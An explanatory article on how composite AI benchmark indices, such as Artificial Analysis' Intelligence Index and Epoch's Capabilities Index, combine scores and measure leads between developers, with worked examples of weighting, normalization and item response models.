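# Composite capability indices and item response models for comparing AI developers

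## What a composite capability index is and why leads are measured with one

A composite capability index combines an AI model's results on several tests into one number. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People use the number to rank models, follow progress over the years, and estimate how far one developer is ahead of another. Measuring a lead requires more of an index than ranking does, because the size of the gap between developers matters as well as their order.

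The size of a lead can change considerably even when the models do not. In October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded several of the tests in its Intelligence Index, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and build on (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*); the developer of a *proprietary* model keeps them private. In the new ranking, the leader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were still about a week from release.

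### Why one benchmark cannot track a lead for long

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model completes under the rules set by the benchmark's makers. FrontierCode 2.0, for instance, consists of 132 coding tasks in real open-source projects, and an attempt that fails any blocking check gets zero. When Artificial Analysis ran it, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, was therefore at least 18 points behind Claude. Yet in the same round of results, Kimi beat every other model measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the company also classes as a coding benchmark, with a score of 67%. Six models took first place on at least one of the index's nine benchmarks.

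Relying on one benchmark is therefore risky even for a single day's comparison. It is riskier over months because benchmarks reach *saturation*, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Once the leader's score is close to 100%, it can barely rise while the follower's keeps rising, so the gap between their scores shrinks whether or not the gap in ability does.

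Benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, and that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, as saturated when it announced version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index on September 4. Parts of a benchmark can saturate before the whole does. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts at launch, so the Intelligence Index counts only the other 40.

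Benchmarks also separate models poorly at the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI gives the example of a bad model and an extremely bad one that both score 0%, so the benchmark can't show which is better. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, comes close to this for many developers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it, while most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%. These scores clearly show that OpenAI is ahead of those models, but they are a poor way to compare those models with one another.

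Switching to a new benchmark whenever the old one saturates makes it hard to follow a lead across several years, because models from different eras have rarely taken the same tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, describes the industry as doing roughly this, with developers improving on each benchmark until it saturates and everyone stops caring about it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. If one model scores 70% on one benchmark and another model scores 40% on a different one, there is no way to tell which is better unless something connects the benchmarks.

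Combining benchmarks partly solves these problems. A broad enough set includes some tests that are still hard for the strongest models and some that the weakest can pass, and a model's unusual strength in one area counts for less. Benchmarks also agree with one another more than their subjects would suggest. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The correlation was 0.68 for pairs from different subject areas, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same area. Some models may still specialize, but the benchmarks agree enough to make a single score worth trying.

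### Weighted averages and estimated scales

The simpler method is a weighted average. The makers of the index choose a *roster*, the set of benchmarks that the index includes at a given time, and give each benchmark a percentage weight. Artificial Analysis uses this method for its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the total. The company runs the tests itself, under common settings. The arithmetic is easy to follow, and readers who think coding deserves more than a quarter can see which weight to dispute. The drawback is that changing the roster can change the scores even when the models stay the same. Version 4.0, in January 2026, used harder tests, and the AI news site The Decoder noted that the top score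 fell from 73 to 50.

Indices in the other family use a statistical model to infer capability, which nobody observes directly, from the pattern of results. This kind of model, called an *item response model*, comes from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. The statistical model estimates a *capability* for each AI model and, for each benchmark, a *difficulty* and a *slope*, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if AI models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, so nobody sets the difficulty by hand. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) belongs to this family, as does the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 and describes as one consistent scale for models released years apart.

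The method can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. It assumes that capability is a single quantity, which Ho and colleagues admit is false but adopt because it is simple. The units are set by convention. Epoch scales its index so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150 respectively. Models whose scores are fixed in this way are called *anchors*.

### A toy example

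Suppose three models take two benchmarks, one easy and one hard.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Plain average | Difficulty-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 50% | 74.9 | 120 |
| B | 98.8% | 10% | 54.4 | 110 |
| C | 90% | 1.2% | 45.6 | 100 |

A leads B by 20.5 points on the plain average, and B leads C by 8.8. Anyone reading that column would conclude that A is far ahead and that B and C are close.

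The last column is based on odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On the hard benchmark, A's odds are 1 to 1, B's are 1 to 9 and C's are 1 to 81. On the easy benchmark, they are 729 to 1, 81 to 1 and 9 to 1. On both benchmarks, the odds multiply by nine from C to B and again from B to A. An item response model treats equal multiplications of the odds on the same benchmark as equal steps in capability. If each ninefold step is worth ten points and C is set at 100, B scores 110 and A scores 120, so the two leads are the same size.

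The leads in the average differ in size because of where the models fall relative to the benchmarks. The hard benchmark measures the range of ability between A and B well. B and C both fall between the two benchmarks, where scores are near the maximum on the easy one and near zero on the hard one, so most of the difference between them doesn't show up in the average. Adding a third benchmark can change the leads even though the models stay the same. If it is of middling difficulty, and A scores 96% on it, B 75% and C 25%, then A's lead over B in the three-way average hardly changes, at about 21 points, while B's lead over C rises from 8.8 points to more than 22.

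The example makes the estimated scale look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the scores fit the method's assumed curves exactly. Real scores are noisier. On a 100-question benchmark, the difference between 98.8% and 99.9% is about one question, and a mistake in the answer key could account for it. The plain average can also still be useful. A buyer whose work resembles an even mix of those two benchmarks would get about 20 more tasks in every hundred done by switching from B to A.

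Real benchmarks stretch and squeeze gaps in a similar way. Epoch estimates that WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult but have different slopes. A model that moves from 145 to 150 on the ECI should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML, from 49% to 59%, and 24 points on ARC-AGI, from 48% to 72%.

### Who publishes the indices, and who uses them

Two organizations publish the three indices introduced so far. Epoch AI maintains the ECI, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from the paper by Ho and colleagues, three of whom work at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also paid for the work, and it develops the Gemini models that the index ranks. Epoch, however, describes the ECI as its own independent product, with full rights over it. The code is public, so anyone can rerun the calculation.

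The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) describes Artificial Analysis as an independent benchmarking and analysis company. It publishes both a weighted average, the Intelligence Index, and an estimated scale, the Progress Index. Its *AI Trends* page uses the Intelligence Index to compare the leading models of each laboratory and country, and the Progress Index to plot progress over time, including that of open-weight models against proprietary ones.

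The company's rankings are widely read. VentureBeat reported that developers and corporate buyers watch them closely, and The Decoder's headline called scores of 50, 49 and 48 a three-way tie. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, expects such measures to always inform policy but complains that they compress too many error bars and weaknesses into one metric. Globaia's public dashboard used the Intelligence Index until November 2026. It then switched to Epoch's scale because version 5 of the index had re-scored only the newest models and could no longer show the race from 2023 onward.

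AI labs also use composite indices. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of outside notes on the organization. Anthropic's figures can't be compared with Epoch's because too few results connect the internal data with the public data.

### Three questions inside "who is ahead, and by how much"

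In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and a newsletter about language models, compares models on the Progress Index. He wanted a common scale over time, and the Intelligence Index's tests change between versions. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were public by then, led the open-weight models with 337, which was 31 points behind. A proprietary model had first reached that score 93 days earlier.

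Which of two models scores higher is the easiest question to answer, and the answer is the least sensitive to how people build the scale. The order of models can be much more stable than the spacing between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economics paper, estimated model quality from benchmark results to measure how fast AI prices were falling for a given quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination (test material leaking into training data) barely changed the ranking, which correlated with the original at 0.998. But it changed the gaps between models enough to shift the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, against a headline fall of 0.73.

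The *points gap* is the number of points separating two models, here 31. It means little outside its own index. In October the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI gives an average gap of 8 ECI points since January 2026. A gap of 31 is not necessarily a bigger lead than either of these, because the units differ. Even within one index, a point has no natural size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example that a person who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. Epoch therefore compares a gap with a familiar one, describing 8 ECI points as about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

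The *catch-up lag* is the time the follower takes to reach a score that the leader has already reached. It is measured in days or months, which are the same on every index, so it is the more natural measure for a race between developers. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 is four months; an earlier Epoch AI analysis gave a lag of three months and a score gap of about 7 points.

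Points do not convert to days at a fixed rate. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points and 93 days behind the leader, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 45 points and 177 days behind. The first 31 points below the leader therefore correspond to an average of three days each, and the next 14 to six days each. The rate varies because the leader's score jumps whenever a new model comes out, and a follower's lag depends on which jump it has just matched. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days in December, although its score had not changed.

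## Weighted averages: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

To compute the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis puts each of a model's scores on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by the benchmark's *nominal weight* (the percentage that the index's rules assign to it) and adds up the results:

index score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a score and each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. The company chooses which benchmarks to include, how to weight them, and how to score a model's work on each one. The scoring rules can change a model's lead just as much as the weights can, though readers tend to argue about the weights.

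### What goes into version 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis splits each category's 25% among its benchmarks as follows.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | A rating based on comparisons with other models' work |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives completed; zero for breaking a guardrail |
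| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | Meeting every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Weighted checklist score; zero for failing a blocking check |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Passing every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Passing every test |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | A correct answer |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) |
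| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | A correct answer |

AA-Briefcase simulates weeks-long business projects with thousands of source files. AutomationBench-AA covers office routines in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. GDP.pdf tests reasoning over long professional documents, and AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in 42 topics. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam.

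The four categories are more balanced by subject than by type of work. Five of the benchmarks (AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench sets) require a model to act as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. These five hold 60% of the weight and are spread across three of the four categories, so a model that is good at long stretches of tool use gains in all three.

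Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so developers cannot choose conditions that favor their own models. Every model gets the same prompts and agent software. The company retries failed calls up to 30 times and uses a standard setting for randomness unless the developer recommends another.

Using the same settings for every model can still favor some of them. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, 272 of them with images. Models that can't read images get only the text of those 272, but Artificial Analysis still grades them on all 1,000. The choice of judge model could also favor some models. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers to reduce bias toward models from a judge's own developer. On GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which hold 45% of the weight, the only judge is an OpenAI model. This probably matters little on AA-Omniscience and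 HLE-Diamond, where the judge only compares an answer with a known correct one. There is more room for bias on GDP.pdf and FrontierCode, where the judge has to decide whether a piece of work meets a criterion.

The settings also don't equalize how long models reason. On Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, the OpenAI model scores 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. That 14-point spread is larger than the 12-point lead Claude Opus 5.5 had over Kimi K3.1 Pro when version 5 came out. The scores below are for maximum effort unless otherwise noted.

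### From component scores to an index score

Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, makes a convenient example. On Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page, it has 58.3% on AutomationBench-AA, 22.0% on GDP.pdf and a rating of 1496 on AA-Briefcase, which converts to 49.8 on the 0–100 scale. AA-Briefcase holds 15 of the category's 25 percentage points, or 60% of it, and the other two hold 20% each. Its knowledge-work score is therefore

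0.60 × 49.8 + 0.20 × 58.3 + 0.20 × 22.0 = 45.9

In science, Kimi K3 has 8.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 40.5% on CritPt, which gives

0.60 × 8.1 + 0.40 × 40.5 = 21.1

Each category makes up a quarter of the index, so knowledge work adds 11.5 points and science adds 5.3. The total can't be calculated because Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3's FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience results only at low effort.

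In Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. The average of these four scores is 26.05, and the model's official index score is 26.0. Raschka warns readers against rebuilding official totals this way, and the match won't always be so close. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model, but the rating on the model's own page can keep changing.

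The weights also imply a value for each question, which varies by benchmark. Each of the 40 physics questions in CritPt is worth 2.5% of that benchmark, or 0.25 index points. Each of the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions adds about 0.003 points through accuracy, so it takes 75 of them to equal one CritPt question. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, a difference equal to four CritPt questions.

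### Normalization as a hidden weight

Scores in different units must be converted to a common scale before they can be averaged. This conversion, called *normalization*, determines how many index points a given improvement adds.

The clearest case is AA-Briefcase, whose result is an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess and place competitors on a scale according to who beats whom. On the conventional scale, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about three games in four. To get the AA-Briefcase rating, Artificial Analysis has judges compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation, and it converts the models' checklist results into artificial matches. It fixes one model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, at 1000. For the index, it then applies this formula:

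normalized score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1, so a rating of 500 or less scores 0 and a rating of 2500 or more scores 1. An advantage of 200 Elo points is 200/2000, or 10% of the scale, which adds 1.5 index points at a weight of 15%. If the divisor were 1000, the same advantage would add 3 points, as it would if the benchmark's weight were doubled to 30%.

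That holds only while both models' ratings stay inside the range. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest AA-Briefcase rating at launch, 1812, and Kimi K3's is 1496. Under the company's formula, that difference is worth 2.4 index points. If the scale ended at 1500 instead of 2500, Sonnet would get full marks and Kimi K3 just under, so the difference would be worth 0.06 points. If the scale ran from 1000 to 2000, the difference would be worth 4.7 points. The nominal weight is 15% in all three cases.

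Index scores also depend on how the company fits the ratings. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an AA-Briefcase rating of 1543 for Kimi K3, 47 points above its current rating. Version 1.1 of the benchmark, released later, changed only the statistical method for fitting ratings, though new opponents may account for part of the drop. At the current divisor, a 47-point change in rating moves a model's index score by about 0.35 points. Freezing each model's rating prevents this drift. The company says it may change the formula's limits as models improve.

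Using raw percentages is itself a choice of normalization, because it sets full marks at 100% even where no model comes close. The best score at launch was 33% on GDP.pdf and 78% on AutomationBench-AA. Both benchmarks have a weight of 5%, so the top score contributed 1.7 index points on the first and 3.9 on the second. Many composite indices outside AI rescale each component so that the best performer gets 100. Doing that here would triple the influence of GDP.pdf, and it would also make every model's index score depend on the best score on each benchmark.

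#### All-or-nothing scoring

A GDP.pdf task has about 13 criteria on average, and an attempt earns credit only if it meets all of them. This rule widens the gaps between strong models and narrows those between weak ones. Suppose one model meets each criterion with a probability of 95% and another with 90%, and that failures are independent. The chance of meeting all 13 is 0.95¹³, or 51%, for the first model and 0.90¹³, or 25%, for the second, so a difference of 5 percentage points per criterion becomes 26 points per task. At 60% and 50% per criterion, both models almost never complete a task, and a difference of 10 points shrinks to about a tenth of a point.

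Real failures cluster on hard tasks, so the true stretching is probably milder. Still, all-or-nothing rules widen the gaps between models that get most details right and hide the gaps between models that don't. The rules make practical sense because a report with one serious error may be useless to the person who asked for it. Artificial Analysis also publishes the average share of criteria met on GDP.pdf, but doesn't use it in the index.

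#### The hallucination component

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index. Accuracy, with a weight of 10%, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The other score, with a weight of 5%, is 100% minus the *hallucination rate*. To get this rate, the company takes the questions that the model did not answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a false answer instead of, say, admitting that it didn't know.

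The denominator is therefore the questions the model missed, which makes a big difference for strong models. On an older version of the question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured hallucination rates of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5, whose accuracies were 67.2% and 65.4%. At a weight of 5%, the 9-point difference in hallucination rates changes the index by 0.45 points. If the denominator were all questions, the rates would be 23.8% and 22.0%, and the difference would change the index by only 0.09 points, a fifth as much.

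It can also slightly lower a model's score when the model learns more and makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model with Fable 5.1's rates is asked 1,000 questions. It gets 672 right and 238 wrong, and mostly declines the other 90. If it then learns the answers to ten questions it used to decline, its accuracy rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But its non-hallucination rate falls from 90 out of 328 (27.4%) to 80 out of 318 (25.2%), which subtracts 0.11. The net loss is too small to affect any ranking, but it would be hard to guess from the nominal weights.

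### How much each benchmark adds to a lead

Because the index is a sum, a lead splits exactly into one contribution from each benchmark. For models A and B,

lead of A over B = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + wₙ(Aₙ − Bₙ)

where A₁ and B₁ are the two models' scores on the first benchmark, and so on. Each term is a nominal weight times a difference in scores. That product is the benchmark's *effective weight* for the pair, meaning how much it in fact moves the difference between their index scores. A benchmark with a large nominal weight can have an effective weight near zero if the two models score about the same on it.

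Artificial Analysis published enough scores at launch to calculate most of this sum for Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's FrontierCode entry is an upper limit, because the best open-weight score on that benchmark was 28%.

| Benchmark | Nominal weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
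| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five together | 50% | – | – | about 0.9 or less |
| Whole index | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 |

Benchmarks making up half of the index's nominal weight produced nearly all of Claude's lead over Kimi. Rounding in the published scores could change the figure for the other half by about a point, which would not affect this conclusion. Kimi beat Claude on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so that benchmark reduced Claude's lead.

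The effective weights depend on which two models are compared. Between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, HLE-Diamond contributed only 0.4 points to Claude's lead, against 3.1 in the comparison with Kimi. Terminal-Bench-Science, the largest contributor in the table, reduced Claude's lead by 0.6 points because GPT-6 Astra scored higher on it. Between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 12.6% to 67%, which added 5.4 index points. The score on Terminal-Bench-Science rose from 8.1% to 34%, which added only 3.9 points even though that benchmark has a higher nominal weight.

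As a benchmark saturates, its effective weight falls toward zero, whatever its nominal weight. Kimi K3 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, which the index no longer includes. If that benchmark still had a weight of 10%, a model with a perfect score would gain only 0.65 index points over Kimi K3. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, and Claude Opus 5.5 gains 4.1 points over Kimi K3 there by scoring 68% to Kimi K3's 26.9%. A very hard benchmark also does little to separate low-scoring models. Many open-weight models score under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, so it can put at most 1.5 index points between any two of them.

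Replacing a benchmark therefore changes the effective weights even if the percentages stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in June, it moved to harder test sets partly because they separate the leading models better. This is sensible for a ranking, which is of little use if every model ties, but it makes the size of a lead harder to measure. Gaps are widest on tests that leaders mostly pass and followers mostly fail, so choosing tests that separate models well also affects how large the leads look.

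### The case for and against chosen weights

The best argument for hand-chosen weights is that readers can see and dispute them. Weights from a statistical procedure are harder to dispute, and they may depend more on which benchmarks happen to vary together than on which abilities people need.

Weights can also be chosen to reflect real use. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for several professional fields, built mostly from the same benchmarks. It weights each ability by how often it comes up in the field's work, using a classification of work activities modeled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. AutomationBench-AA has a weight of 35% in the strategy and operations index and 5% in the law index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best model at launch, scored 78% on this benchmark, almost 20 points more than Kimi K3. That difference adds 6.9 points to Argon's score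 relative to K3's in the strategy and operations index and 1 point in the law index, and both figures can be right because the fields involve different work.

The general index isn't designed for a particular kind of user, which makes its weights harder to defend. Artificial Analysis describes it as covering tasks that reflect real-world usage, yet 40 research-level physics questions count for twice as much as 657 office workflows, and few people ask a chatbot about physics at that level. There may be good reasons for this, such as wanting to measure the limits of models' abilities as well as how often people use them. But then the weights depend on a view of what intelligence is, and giving each of the four categories a quarter of the weight is a convention rather than a requirement of the data.

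The choice of weights affects the size of Claude's lead over Kimi much more than its direction. The lead is 12 points under the company's weights. Based on the contributions in the table, it would have been about 7 points if the company had left out HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science and scaled up the other weights in proportion. It would have been about 14 if the company had kept everything and doubled HLE-Diamond's weight to 20%, reducing the rest in proportion. None of these designs is obviously wrong, and Claude is ahead in all of them.

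### When a strength makes up for a failure

A weighted average lets a good result in one area offset a bad one in another. The literature on composite indicators, which developed around country rankings, calls this *compensation*. The standard reference is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It gives the example of two countries measured on four indicators, where one scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different.

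The *Handbook* concludes that weights in an average act as exchange rates between components, regardless of the importance their makers meant them to express. In the Intelligence Index, one percentage point on Terminal-Bench-Science raises the score as much as 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 3 points on GDP.pdf or 20 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, so it would need to beat Claude by 37.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to make up the difference. Whether that trade is fair depends on whether anyone who needs scientific work would accept extra coding ability instead.

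The index is a weighted average, so a high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another, without limit. Artificial Analysis often doesn't allow this kind of offsetting within a single benchmark. For example, a model that breaks a guardrail on an AutomationBench-AA task gets zero for that task, however many objectives it completed.

#### Geometric means

One way to restrict compensation is to multiply scores instead of adding them. The *geometric mean* of four scores is the fourth root of their product. In the *Handbook*'s example, it is 2.1 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one. Mistral Large 4's four category scores have an ordinary average of 26.05 and a geometric mean of 23.7, so using the geometric mean would lower its result by more than two points. Developers would also gain more by improving their weak categories. One more point in science, Mistral's worst category,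 would raise its geometric mean by 0.44, while one more point in knowledge work, its best, would raise it by 0.14. Either would raise the ordinary average by 0.25.

A geometric mean would also remove some of the hidden weights. If every model's score on GDP.pdf tripled, all the index scores would grow by the same factor, so the ratios between models would stay the same and the benchmark's low ceiling would no longer matter. AA-Briefcase would still be a problem, because subtracting 500 from an Elo rating changes the ratios between scores.

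A weighted geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero, and a single zero makes the whole mean zero. If the index used one to combine its benchmarks, solving two of the 70 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks instead of one would raise a model's index score by 11%, compared with 0.2 points in the present index. Many open-weight models score under 10% on that benchmark, so with a geometric mean, luck on one or two tasks could reorder them.

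#### Ranks

Rank-based methods use only the order of the models on each benchmark, not the size of their scores. They need no normalization, because the choice of divisor or ceiling doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. In a simple version, a model earns one point on each benchmark for every rival it beats.

The weakness of counting wins is that the result for two models can depend on a third. In the launch results, taking each model's best published setting, Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond but loses to it on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, so they tie at two points each. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, trails GPT-6 Astra on all four benchmarks and trails Claude on all but CritPt. Adding it to the comparison gives GPT-6 Astra four more points and Claude three, so GPT-6 Astra leads 6 to 5, although neither model has changed.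 With a weighted average on fixed scales, adding a third model does not change the first two models' scores.

Zhang and Hardt studied this kind of instability in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They treat a multi-task benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's theorem about voting then applies to rank-based methods. Under the theorem, no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two candidates must not depend on a third. Zhang and Hardt also examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking moved in response to changes that should have been irrelevant.

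Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, so for an index like this one the trade-off is an observed pattern that may have exceptions. It is still a reason to be cautious about close results. Six different models each lead at least one of the Intelligence Index's nine benchmarks, and a one-point lead at the top of the index could easily reverse if the benchmarks were scaled in another reasonable way. A large lead is less likely to reverse, but rank-based methods can't show that a lead is large, because they count Claude's win over GPT-6.1 Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% to 58%) the same as its win over Kimi K3.1 Pro (59% to 34%).

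## Item response models: estimating capability and difficulty together

Some benchmarks count several times as much as others in an item response model, even though the model has no nominal weights. How much each benchmark counts depends on the curves the model fits to the results.

### Students, questions and the logistic curve

In educational testing, the simplest item response model, the *one-parameter logistic model*, gives every student an ability θ and every question a difficulty b. The probability P of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

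P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. Each unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7.

The *two-parameter* model adds a slope a for each question, which testing specialists call its discrimination:

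P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a slope of 2, a student whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering it correctly. A steep question separates students who almost always get it right from those who almost never do. If the slope is near zero, strong and weak students do about equally well. The toy example with models A, B and C used this formula, with difficulties of 90 and 120 for its two benchmarks and a slope of 0.22 for both. At that slope, the odds of a correct answer rise ninefold for every ten points of ability.

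The slope also determines how much a right answer counts. When students have all taken the same questions, the one-parameter model ranks them by how many they got right. The two-parameter model ranks them by the sum of the slopes of the questions they got right, so a question with a slope of 2 counts twice as much as one with a slope of 1. A right answer on a hard question counts as much as one on an easy question with the same slope, but difficulty does matter when students have taken different questions.

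*Item information* measures how much one answer narrows down a student's ability. In the two-parameter model it equals

a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Doubling a question's slope quadruples its information at a given P. For a question with a slope of 1, the information is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 99%, so about 25 questions that a student gets right 99% of the time provide as much information as one that the student gets right half the time. This is the reasoning behind the Intelligence Index's smaller, harder version of CritPt.

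### One benchmark, one item

Epoch AI uses the two-parameter formula, but the "item" is a whole benchmark instead of a question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The left side is now the share of the benchmark the model is expected to complete, rather than the probability of one right answer. Ho and colleagues justify the S-curve on practical grounds. They expected scores to rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark was too easy or too hard, and the S-curve is a smooth version of that shape.

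Epoch's own example compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.386, and a score of 20% has log-odds of −1.386. The capability gap between the two scores is therefore 2 × 1.386 / α, or 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI.

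Epoch AI interprets the slope as reflecting how widely a benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. If all the problems were about equally hard, a model would go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a few points of capability. If they ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, its score would rise slowly as its capability increased. WeirdML, which has a shallower slope than ARC-AGI, separates nearby models less well but can separate models over a much wider range of capability.

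An index that spans several years needs benchmarks of very different difficulties. In an older version of Epoch's fit, GPT-4 from March 2023 had a capability of 126 and scored 92% on GSM8K, which has school-level maths problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which has competition problems. GPT-5, with a capability of 150, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

Ho and colleagues use whole-benchmark average scores so that they can include the many benchmarks with no public record of which questions each model got right. They report covering far more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier applications of item response theory to language models.

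They also describe the drawback. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, and all of them enter the fit as one number. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give the fit two numbers and roughly double the benchmark's influence, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Deciding what counts as one benchmark therefore affects how much weight its questions get, even if the benchmark's makers didn't intend this.

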